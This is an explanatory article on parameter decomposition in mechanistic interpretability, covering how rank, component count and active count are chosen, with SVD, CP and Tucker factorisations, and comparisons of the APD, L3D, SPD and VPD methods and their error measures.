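# Choosing the rank and the number of components when decomposing neural network weights

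## What is decomposed and which numbers must be chosen

Parameter decomposition is a family of techniques in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. There may be millions or billions of them, and their layout doesn't show which ones belong to which part of the computation. Parameter decomposition rewrites the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, in the hope that each piece does one job that a person can understand. Anyone using such a method must choose how complex a piece may be, how many pieces to allow, and how many may be in use at once.

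### Matrices, outer products and rank

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. At each stage of processing, the network represents its input (a word in a sentence, say) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A weight matrix W turns one activation vector, x, into another, y = Wx. If x has d₂ entries and y has d₁, then W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns.

The simplest kind of nonzero matrix is an outer product of two vectors. For a vector u with d₁ entries and a vector v with d₂ entries, the outer product uvᵀ is the d₁-by-d₂ matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second row is twice the first. Multiplying an input x by uvᵀ gives u scaled by the dot product of v and x, so an input at right angles to v gives an output of zero. Researchers say the matrix "reads" along v and "writes" along u, because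 it responds to only one direction in the input and its output always lies along one direction.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. The example above has rank one. Change its last entry from 2 to 3 and neither row is a multiple of the other any more, so it takes two outer products to build the matrix and its rank is two. Rank can never exceed the smaller of the two dimensions. (Some networks also store weights in arrays with more than two axes, which have several notions of rank and their own factorisations, such as Tucker and CP.)

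A matrix has only one rank, but there are many ways to write it as a sum. For example, the identity matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of a matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner and another with a single 1 in the bottom right. It is also the sum of the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) and the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Both sums use two rank-one pieces, and nothing in the matrix favours either. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to things the network does. The evidence for that has to come from running the network on data.

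### Why researchers decompose weights

Most earlier work decomposed activations rather than weights. The best-known tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of those directions match recognisable concepts. This describes what the network represents at one point, but not which weights produced that information or what later weights do with it.

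Another problem is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary tends to replace one broad direction with several narrower ones, so the list of concepts depends on the size the researcher picked. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that pieces of the weights are less prone to splitting because they have to add up to the original network. That requirement is not enough by itself, since cutting any piece in two leaves the sum unchanged. Later methods also require that the network's output be preserved when any combination of unused pieces is removed, which is much harder to satisfy with invented fragments.

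Researchers call each piece a component and hope it will be a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be stored across many neurons in several layers but still correspond to one direction in the space of all the weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs for which the network uses the fact, while deleting the direction makes no difference on other inputs. Ablation means deleting a component wholly or partly.

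*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists what recent methods require. The pieces must sum to the original weights, the inactive ones must be removable in any combination without changing the output, each piece must be as simple as possible, and each input must need as few pieces as possible. These requirements presuppose that the network has separable parts, which it would not have if it used all of its machinery on every input.

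### Four methods

Braun and colleagues' Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) rebuilds a network's weights as a sum of components, each the size of the whole network. For every input, it estimates how much each component contributed to the output, keeps the few that contributed most (top-k), and trains those few to reproduce the output on their own. A penalty pushes the components towards low rank.

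*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which reconstructs gradients rather than the weights themselves. These gradients measure how small changes to the weights would alter the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. The components, called subnetworks, have a low rank fixed in advance, and a small number of them must be enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input.

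*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) returns to rebuilding the weights, but from much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A small trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then shrinks the less important subcomponents by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. Subcomponents that act together can later be merged into one component.

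Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried SPD on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found a few subcomponents that were active only on one athlete's name. Suppressing that athlete's subcomponents made the model much less likely to name the right sport and barely affected the other sentence. This is close to the blue-sky picture, but the evidence comes from only two sentences. They also cite earlier work showing that one can edit a fact in a place where the network does not store it.

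adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) is SPD's successor. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept the rank-one subcomponents and added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random ones had missed serious faults. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Results on larger models are weaker so far. When Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, an AI judge asked to spot the example that did not belong with a given piece did no better than chance. They were testing VPD against a method of their own.

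### The three numbers

The first number is the rank of each piece, r. The second is the number of pieces allowed, which researchers call the capacity, C. The third is the active number, L0, which is how many pieces are in use on one input or at one position in a text. The methods differ in which of these the user sets directly.

| Method | Rank of a piece | Number allowed | Active number |
|---|---|---|---|
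| APD | Kept low by a penalty | Set by the user | Set as an average (top-k) |
| L3D | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set as an average (top-k) |
| SPD and VPD | Always one | Set by the user | Emerges in training, under a penalty |

In the VPD decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were alive at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical position, 205 were in use, an average of between eight and nine per matrix. Some were used much more often than others, and two of the subcomponents that steer attention towards recent words were in use at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions.

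In L3D's test on a small story-writing model, Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block into 100 subnetworks, gave each a rank of about a tenth of the original dimensions, and kept the strongest 10 per cent, or about ten per sample. The counts alone don't show that this is a simpler account than VPD's 205, because L3D's subnetworks are much bigger and cover only one block, while VPD's 205 cover four layers.

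The same difficulty arises within a single matrix. A rank-eight piece is, by definition, a sum of eight outer products:

P = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u₈v₈ᵀ

Someone who wants a more expressive decomposition can therefore raise the rank of each piece from one to eight or allow eight times as many rank-one pieces. Both options can add up to the same matrices, but they differ in which parts can be ablated separately. A method ablates a piece by multiplying it by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. A rank-eight piece has one mask, which scales all eight of its parts equally, while eight rank-one pieces have eight masks and can be on or off in 256 combinations. The separate pieces can imitate the rank-eight piece by sharing the same mask value, but the rank-eight piece cannot imitate separate pieces with different mask values. Using separate pieces also increases the number of active pieces, because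 a job that needs all eight directions counts as eight active pieces instead of one.

The two schemes also differ in what the interpreter has to label. A rank-eight piece needs only one label, but there is no preferred way to split it into read and write directions. If U is the matrix with the eight u vectors as columns and V holds the v vectors, then P = UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible 8-by-8 matrix A. Different choices of A give different sets of eight read and write directions but the same P. Eight rank-one pieces need eight labels, and each piece has a definite read direction and write direction. This helps if the pieces act separately, but the individual directions mean little if the pieces always act together.

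Bushnaq and colleagues studied a toy network whose output matrix had rank 50. SPD decomposed the matrix into 50 subcomponents that activated together, and each looked like noise on its own. They concluded that the matrix was a single component of rank 50.

### What the pieces cost to store

A rank-r piece of a d₁-by-d₂ matrix consists of r pairs of vectors, so storing it takes r(d₁ + d₂) numbers. In the model that VPD decomposed, each attention matrix is 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 numbers. A rank-one piece of it takes 1,536 numbers and a rank-eight piece takes 12,288. Storing 96 rank-eight pieces therefore takes as many numbers as storing 768 rank-one pieces. Both take 1,179,648 numbers, twice as many as the original matrix.

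In general, C pieces cost C × r × (d₁ + d₂), so the bill depends only on the product of count and rank. Memory gives no reason to prefer 96 larger pieces to 768 smaller ones. It does give a strong reason to avoid full-size pieces. If each of the 96 took up a whole 768-by-768 matrix, as an APD component does, they would need 56.6 million numbers, which is 48 times as many. Storing a piece as vectors stops saving space at rank 384, where the formula gives the size of the full matrix. (It also leaves out the function that predicts causal importance in SPD and VPD, which for VPD is a transformer in its own right.)

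### Superposition

Decomposing a 768-by-768 matrix can require more than 768 outer products. That many are enough to build any matrix of this size, but the pieces also have to match the separate jobs that the matrix does, and there can be more jobs than rows. A network can do this many jobs through superposition, the use of overlapping directions to hold more features or circuits than it has dimensions. The overlap causes some interference, which stays small when only a few features are present at a time.

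The standard illustration is a toy network trained to compress five inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two. After training, the five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When only the third input is present, setting the other four columns to zero has almost no effect on the output. The natural pieces are therefore five matrices, each of which keeps one column and is zero elsewhere. Each has rank one because it is the outer product of its column and a vector with a 1 in the matching position and zeros elsewhere. Braun and colleagues note that singular value decomposition, the textbook way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, can return no more parts than the rank. Here it can return at most two, so it cannot find these five.

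Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for this matrix. Five came to match its five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. The researchers then inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix in the middle of the network, and SPD decomposed it into two subcomponents. Both matrices have rank two, but the first performs five operations that the network needs at different times, while the identity matrix passes everything through and is needed on almost every input.

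In the pentagon example, each weight belongs to a single job. Chrisman and colleagues also tested what they call circuit superposition, in which different jobs share the same weights. They trained a network with ten inputs and five hidden units to output mixtures of its inputs, so the weights leading to any one output had to serve several inputs. L3D, with ten rank-one subnetworks, recovered one subnetwork for each input. Sorting individual weights into separate groups could not have recovered these subnetworks, because they share weights.

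In the VPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model whose feed-forward matrices measure 768 by 3,072 or the reverse. The rank of these matrices cannot exceed 768, but they gave each one 3,072 or 3,584 subcomponents. In every layer, two of the four attention matrices received 1,024 subcomponents and the other two received 512. That is too few to rebuild a full-rank matrix exactly, and VPD puts whatever is missing into a separate remainder that it trains to be small and unnecessary.

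## Choosing how to factorise a weight matrix or a higher-order tensor

The quickest way to split a weight matrix into rank-one pieces is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no training and no data. It writes a matrix W of rank n as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

The u vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Because the vectors have length one, each singular value is the size of its piece.

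By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the first k pieces of the SVD and dropping the rest gives a matrix at least as close to W as any other matrix of rank k or less. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, keeping two pieces gives a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, which is about 4 per cent of 130, the sum of all four squares. The best rank-three approximation is the best rank-two approximation plus one more piece, so a single SVD gives the lowest possible error at every rank.

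The guarantee covers only the weights. An error in the weights may do no harm if it lies along a direction that the activations rarely take, and data-weighted versions of the SVD take this into account.

### Why singular pieces may not match separate jobs

Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix performs two computations. One reads along (1, 0) and writes to the first output, and the other reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the second, so the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The two read directions are about 53 degrees apart, but the SVD can only return directions at right angles. Its larger rank-one component has both rows equal to (0.8, 0.4), and its smaller one has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4).

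The larger piece reads along a direction between the two original ones and writes equally to both outputs, while the smaller piece corrects the difference. Ablating either piece damages both jobs. Even so, the larger piece is a better approximation by the Eckart–Young measure than either of the real jobs. Keeping only the larger piece leaves an error of 20 per cent of the total squared weight, compared with 50 per cent for keeping only one of the jobs.

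The SVD also gives at most as many pieces as the rank, as the pentagon example showed. Even the two pieces it gives there are arbitrary, because the pentagon's singular values are equal and any two perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well.

### What researchers found along singular directions

Researchers have mostly applied the SVD to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Each head has a query-key (QK) matrix, which scores how much one position should attend to another, and an output-value (OV) matrix, which determines what the head passes on. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the OV matrices in CLIP, a model that links images and text, and treats each pair of singular vectors as a direction the head reads and a direction it writes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head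 Channels* (2026) describes a head as a set of channels, each of which passes information when two tokens together activate matching singular vectors.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested the idea on GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and the two matrices of every feed-forward layer, and gave each singular piece a mask between 0 and 1. They froze the model and trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. In the OV and feed-forward matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with activity from a corrupted prompt, typically a slightly different prompt with a different right answer. They used one set of masks for all the prompts in a task, whereas SPD's masks vary with the input.

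The three tasks were naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, choosing between "he" and "she", and completing a year so that it is later than one already given. In the table, a piece counts as kept if its mask stayed above 0.01. KL divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones, and zero means no change.

| Task | Pieces kept | KL divergence | Accuracy (masked / full model) | Exact match |
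|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |

Ahmad and colleagues call the effect of this pruning on the pronoun and year tasks minimal. That is fair for the pronouns but harder to accept for the years, where the exact-match score is 0.33. Many different years are correct in the year task, so a changed answer may still be right, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

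Some individual pieces were easy to interpret. In head 6 of layer 9, which earlier researchers had described as copying names, the largest piece responded to the first token of the text. The seventh separated names (average score +3.52) from actions (−4.44), and the 28th responded to names, usually more strongly at first mention. Cutting the matrix to rank 20 would have removed the 28th, even though it had the highest mask of the three (0.97). Elsewhere, a piece with a singular value of 22.07 promoted words such as "her" and "herself", yet its mask was almost zero on the pronoun task. It was about equally active in "he" and "she" sentences, so it didn't help to tell them apart. A large singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether a task depends on a piece.

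The results on the year task were less clear. In one head, five pieces each gave their highest attention to the relevant year in more than 80 per cent of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as several pieces redundantly supporting the same function. We would also expect this pattern if the SVD had split a single function into perpendicular parts, and the attention scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

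They also replaced each pronoun piece's activity with its average for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions into "she" but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions into "he". When they also doubled the strength of the pieces, those figures rose to 100 and 67 per cent. Reversing every prediction in both directions required a fivefold increase. The pieces affect the choice of pronoun, but they don't fully control it at their normal strength.

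Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify assuming that singular directions match meaningful parts of the computation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give a partial justification in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was paired with another. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors matched the two features. They also prove that in this setting the matrix has rank one and that its singular vectors are the two features, adjusted for overlap with the rest. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the match is exact.

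Singular vectors can match several features at once only if the features are nearly perpendicular. In a larger toy network with 100 features in 50 dimensions, Franco and colleagues had the head use 20 pairs of features. All 40 lined up with singular vectors because training had made them nearly perpendicular. But 40 features can fit at right angles in 50 dimensions, and the researchers had set a different target strength for each pair, which kept the singular values apart. A head that uses more features than its rank cannot fit them all at right angles. Franco and colleagues also found signs of alignment in the GPT-2 and Pythia language models, but their test was indirect. They checked whether a few singular directions account for the attention between two tokens, which would follow if the features were aligned.

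### Low error does not identify the pieces

The freedom that leaves a rank-eight piece without preferred directions applies to the whole matrix too. With the write directions as the columns of a matrix A and the read directions as the rows of a matrix B, any invertible matrix R gives

W = AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B)

In the two-job example, A is the identity matrix and B is W. Choosing R with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns the two jobs into the two singular pieces. Both factorisations reproduce W with zero error.

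Only an R that reorders or rescales the pieces leaves them essentially unchanged. For a matrix of rank 64, such as a QK matrix in GPT-2 small, R has 4,096 entries. Rescaling accounts for 64 of them, which leaves 4,032 numbers that can vary without changing the error.

Choosing a factorisation requires a criterion other than reconstruction error. Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, point out that the SVD is unique only because it requires perpendicular directions, and even then only if the singular values are all different. That requirement is mathematical and is not based on how the network uses its weights. SPD drops it and looks for components such that each input needs only a few of them.

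### CP and Tucker forms

Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, slide small filters across a picture. Their weights form an array with four axes: output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width. An array with any number of axes is called a tensor, and matrix factorisation has two standard extensions to tensors with three or more axes.

The CP form (short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, two names for the same idea) is a sum of rank-one tensors. With three axes, each term is an outer product of three vectors, one per axis:

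xᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ, with r running from 1 to R

The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that sum exactly to it. Storing R such terms for an I-by-J-by-K tensor takes R(I + J + K) numbers.

The Tucker form compresses each axis separately and uses a small core tensor G to say how the compressed axes combine:

xᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σₗₘₙ gₗₘₙ aᵢₗ bⱼₘ cₖₙ

If the core measures L by M by N, the form stores LMN + IL + JM + KN numbers. CP is the special case in which the core has equal sides and is zero off its main diagonal.

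L, M and N are separate choices, so Tucker has a list of ranks instead of a single rank. A matrix needs only one rank because it always has as many independent rows as independent columns. With a third axis, the number of independent directions can differ between axes. For example, a 2-by-2-by-2 array whose front layer is the identity matrix and whose back layer is all zeros needs two directions along each of the first two axes but only one along the third. Its Tucker ranks are therefore [2, 2, 1], and its CP rank is two.

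Like a matrix factorisation, a Tucker decomposition isn't unique. One can replace a factor matrix A with AR, for any invertible matrix R, and undo the change by applying R⁻¹ to the core, so a good fit doesn't determine the directions of A's columns.

### When CP pieces are unique and when they misbehave

CP pieces are often unique. The standard condition, due to Joseph Kruskal, uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. Put the vectors for the three axes into the columns of matrices A, B and C. The decomposition is unique, apart from reordering and rescaling, if

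k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

For an 8-by-8-by-8 tensor, vectors in general position give k-ranks of eight, which add up to 24. The condition then holds for up to 11 pieces, which is more than the length of any axis, and the directions do not have to be perpendicular. A matrix can be treated as a tensor whose third axis has length one, but then C has a k-rank of one, so the sum is at most 2R + 1, one less than the required 2R + 2.

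Uniqueness only means that no other set of R rank-one tensors adds up to the same array. It is not evidence that the network uses the components separately.

Finding the right R is difficult. According to *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009), almost all natural problems involving tensors with three axes, including computing the rank, are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. Kolda and Bader mention a 9-by-9-by-9 tensor whose rank mathematicians had only narrowed to between 18 and 23. In practice, people try different values of R until the fit is good enough.

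Low-rank approximation is less reliable as well. The best single CP term need not be among the best two, so one cannot build up the answer a term at a time as with the SVD. Sometimes there is no best approximation at all. A standard example is this tensor of rank three, where ∘ is the outer product and the two vectors for each axis point in different directions:

X = a₁∘b₁∘c₂ + a₁∘b₂∘c₁ + a₂∘b₁∘c₁

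For any number n, the following tensor has only two terms:

Y = n(a₁ + a₂/n)∘(b₁ + b₂/n)∘(c₁ + c₂/n) − n(a₁∘b₁∘c₁)

Multiplying this out cancels the huge a₁∘b₁∘c₁ parts and leaves the three terms of X plus a remainder that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The fit therefore keeps improving as n grows but is never perfect. As n grows, the two terms of the approximation also grow without limit and almost cancel each other. They would be useless as components, since ablating either one would leave an enormous term with nothing to cancel it.

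De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that, for every size of three-axis tensor with at least two entries along each axis, the tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a region of positive volume, so they are not isolated exceptions. This holds for every measure of distance. For the smallest case, 2-by-2-by-2 tensors, Kolda and Bader report simulations in which about 21 per cent of random tensors had rank three, and a proof that no rank-three tensor of this size has a best rank-two approximation.

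A matrix always has a best approximation of any given rank, and a tensor always has a best rank-one approximation. Tucker approximations with fixed ranks also always have a best solution, because requiring the factor matrices to have orthonormal columns loses no accuracy and keeps the numbers bounded.

### L3D's Tucker settings

L3D uses the Tucker form for all the weights it decomposes. On the small story-writing model, Chrisman and colleagues gave each of the four attention matrices a core of [25, 25], following a rule that each core dimension is one tenth of the original. They don't list the original sizes, but 256 by 256 fits the rule. At that size, the core has 625 numbers and the two factor matrices have 6,400 each, totalling 13,425, compared with 65,536 in the full matrix.

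They also decomposed part of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier. The channel counts in the table are again assumptions that fit the rule.

| Assumed original size | Core | Original numbers | Tucker numbers | Plain low-rank matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | [25, 25] | 65,536 | 13,425 | 12,800 (rank 25) |
| 120 × 40 × 1 × 1 | [12, 4, 1, 1] | 4,800 | 1,650 | 640 (rank 4) |
| 120 × 1 × 5 × 5 | [12, 1, 5, 5] | 3,000 | 1,791 | 1,740 (rank 12) |

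The last column shows that Tucker saves nothing in these cases. For an ordinary matrix, multiplying the core into either factor gives a plain rank-25 product with 625 fewer numbers. The second array is a 120-by-40 matrix, since its other axes have length one. Its 12-by-4 core has rank at most four, so eight of the twelve output directions add nothing. In the third case, the core keeps the 5-by-5 filter whole and compresses only the channels, which amounts to a rank-12 factorisation of a 120-by-25 matrix.

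The rule works even less well for the attention block's bias, a single vector with a core of [25]. If the bias has 256 entries, its Tucker form has 6,425.

These figures are for one direction in weight space, but L3D learns two for each subnetwork. It uses one to measure how strongly a gradient involves the subnetwork and the other to rebuild the gradient. If each direction has its own factors, 100 subnetworks need about 2.7 million numbers for a single 256-by-256 matrix, 41 times as many as the matrix itself contains.

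### What speaks for each form

For a weight matrix, the SVD is the natural first step. It is fast, gives the same answer every time if the singular values differ, and gives the lowest possible weight error at each rank. It can also supply candidate directions for an attention head, which a researcher must then test on data. Freely learned outer products are better when the matrix's functions may overlap or outnumber its rank, provided the training includes a criterion that favours some outer products over others.

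With a convolution, one option is to flatten the array into a matrix, with output channels along one side and everything else along the other. This brings back the SVD and its guarantee, but takes more storage. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution with 64 channels in and 64 out has 36,864 weights:

| Form | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Flattened matrix of rank six | 3,840 |
| Tucker with core [6, 6, 3, 3] | 1,110 |
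| CP with six terms | 804 |

The smaller forms are also more restrictive. Tucker with this core can represent everything that six CP terms can, and the flattened matrix can represent everything that Tucker can. Tucker suits components that may have complex internal structure but that the user will always ablate as a whole, especially if some axes need more directions than others.

CP is more attractive when each term is meant to be a separate component, because its directions are often unique. Users have to keep the terms from growing without limit, for instance by penalising their size. Kolda and Bader warn that the result of the usual fitting method can depend heavily on the starting guess, so users should run the fit several times.

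## Choosing how to measure reconstruction error

Researchers usually stop raising the rank or adding components when the reconstruction error becomes small. But not all methods measure the same error, so a rank that is high enough by one measure can be much too low by another. APD, SPD and VPD compare weights and also compare outputs after removing some of the components, while L3D compares gradients.

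### Distance between weights

APD and SPD train their pieces to add up to the original weights and call the mismatch the faithfulness loss. If Ŵ is the sum of all the pieces of a matrix W, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ (Wᵢⱼ − Ŵᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every entry of every decomposed matrix and N is the number of weights.

When this loss is zero, the pieces together reproduce the original weights, so they behave exactly like the original network. But Braun and colleagues point out that different weights can produce the same behaviour, so pieces that match every output may still not match the weights.

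The raw reconstruction error is hard to interpret because whether it is small depends on how large the weights are. In the VPD decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, the final value was 0.0000024, which is a typical error of about 0.0015 per weight. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues judge the error by its effect on the model's outputs. They advise raising the penalty on weight error tenfold at a time until the model with every subcomponent switched on performs almost as well as the original.

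VPD's separate remainder for each matrix, called the Δ-component, is exactly this mismatch:

Δ = W − Ŵ

Adding Δ back makes the sum exact however bad the subcomponents are, so an exact sum is not evidence of a good decomposition. The decomposition should instead be judged by whether the network needs Δ. VPD fixes Δ's causal importance at zero, so training always treats it as removable. Because Δ can have any rank, it could contain a lot of the network's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise its size because they do not trust the output tests to catch everything.

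### Distance between gradients

L3D takes one gradient g for each input and rebuilds it from a few subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues define the error as

L = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

where ĝ is the rebuilt gradient and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of its summed squared entries. Zero means a perfect match, and returning nothing at all scores 1.

L3D compares each output with a reference output, and the gradient depends on the choice of reference. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output, the average output and the output for another random input. They chose the output for another random input because a uniform reference would favour subnetworks that push outputs to extremes, and an average might be unlike anything the network produces. All three seemed to work in early trials on toy models, though the team did not test this rigorously. Runs with different references reconstruct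 different gradients, so their errors at the same rank are not directly comparable.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the trained weights, and L3D does not require its subnetworks to add up to those weights. We therefore can't infer from a low gradient error what deleting a subnetwork would do. The subnetworks can also be correct when the error is fairly high. On a toy network with five inputs and two hidden units, L3D found the right five subnetworks with an error of 19 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between inputs.

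### Divergence between outputs

SPD and VPD also run the network with some of its pieces weakened and compare the new output with the original. A subcomponent with causal importance g gets the mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The masked pieces add up to a new weight matrix, and for language models the error is the KL divergence

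D = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability for the next token y (a word or part of a word), and q(y) is the probability after ablation. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues draw every r at random and find that one draw per training step is enough. APD makes a narrower comparison, running only the top-k components.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the VPD work why it is not enough to compare outputs with only the important components on. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen so that the component alone gives the right output for that input. One more component, never used, could make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would have no weight error and would reproduce every training output when only the "important" component is on, but it would be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how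 the network works. It fails when the test leaves some of the other components partly on, because they interfere with the output.

### A small example

In a hypothetical example, a layer has the weight matrix W = diag(10, 1), so it multiplies its first input by 10 and leaves its second unchanged. The inputs are uncorrelated, with second moments (average squares) of 0.0001 and 1.

The squared weights add up to 100 + 1 = 101. The rank-one approximation that best fits the weights keeps the 10 and drops the 1, which loses 1/101, or about 1 per cent, of the total. The average squared output is 100 × 0.0001 + 1 × 1 = 1.01, and the same approximation loses 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, of it.

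Now suppose the next layer multiplies the first output by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The first piece then contributes 100 to the average squared final output, and the second still contributes 1.

| Piece kept | Squared weight lost | Squared layer output lost | Squared final output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| The 1 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Adding singular pieces in order until the error falls below 5 per cent gives rank one if the error is measured on the weights, and rank two if it is measured on the layer's output. But a rank-one approximation that keeps only the second piece also brings the output error below 5 per cent.

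The kind of error L3D uses, applied to this layer alone, agrees with the layer-output column. With squared error as the divergence, the gradient for one input is proportional to the outer product of the output difference and the input. The output difference and the input are both usually much larger in their second entry, so the bottom-right weight accounts for about 99 per cent of the squared gradient.

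### Weighting the factorisation by the data

If the layer's output is what matters, the factorisation can minimise that error directly. Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRank*, call their version DataSVD. It looks for the low-rank product UVᵀ that minimises

E‖(W − UVᵀ)x‖²

where x is an input to the layer and E is the average over data. This has an exact solution. Let C be the matrix of second moments, E[xxᵀ]. The error equals the squared distance between WC^½ and UVᵀC^½, so one can take the SVD of WC^½, keep the largest r pieces and multiply the result by C^−½ to undo the weighting (assuming that C is invertible). In the example, WC^½ is diag(0.1, 1). The second piece is now the larger one, and keeping it loses only 1 per cent of the squared output.

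The method needs only a sample of inputs, on the order of a thousand in FlexRank, and its memory use does not grow with the sample size. Zaccone and colleagues credit the idea to work from 2021. Related methods scale the weights by the size of the activations, or by estimates of how sensitive the model's loss is to those weights.

Matching each layer's output still does not guarantee a good final output, as the last column of the example shows. Zaccone and colleagues found that DataSVD alone did not give good small versions of a trained model, so they use it only as a starting point. They then choose ranks across the layers together and retrain the factors to imitate the original model. This suits compression but is a problem for interpretation, because the retrained factors no longer have to add up to weights that the original network used.

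Averaging over the data can also hide jobs that the network rarely does. In the example, the first input has a second moment of 0.0001 whether it is always tiny or is exactly 1 on one data point in 10,000 and zero on the rest. On that rare data point, the first output is 10, typically ten times the size of the second, but rank-one DataSVD discards it. Parameter decomposition is meant to find machinery that the network uses only occasionally, so anyone using a weighted SVD for it should check the error on the data points where a suspected job is active.

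### How much of the model VPD keeps

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the VPD decomposition by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Every row below except the first leaves out the Δ-components.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
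| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that removing the Δ-components does little harm when everything else is on. Random masks do less harm than keeping only the pieces marked as important, because a random mask leaves an unimportant piece at half strength on average. The rounded masks in the rows with thresholds remove unimportant pieces completely. These masks are the closest to how an interpreter explains an output by listing the active pieces.

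Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training run that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a figure of 26.9 per cent means that the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27,000 steps. With only the pieces above 0.5 switched on, it predicts about as well as the original did after 8,000 steps.

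A small rise in loss can correspond to a large deficit in training compute, because a model makes most of its gains early and spends most of the run on small improvements. Here, the last 18 per cent of the compute lowered the loss by about 0.01, and the last 73 per cent lowered it by only 0.13. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.13 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 12 per cent. The lost accuracy took nearly three quarters of the training compute to acquire, and it may include many of the rarer skills that an interpreter would like to find.

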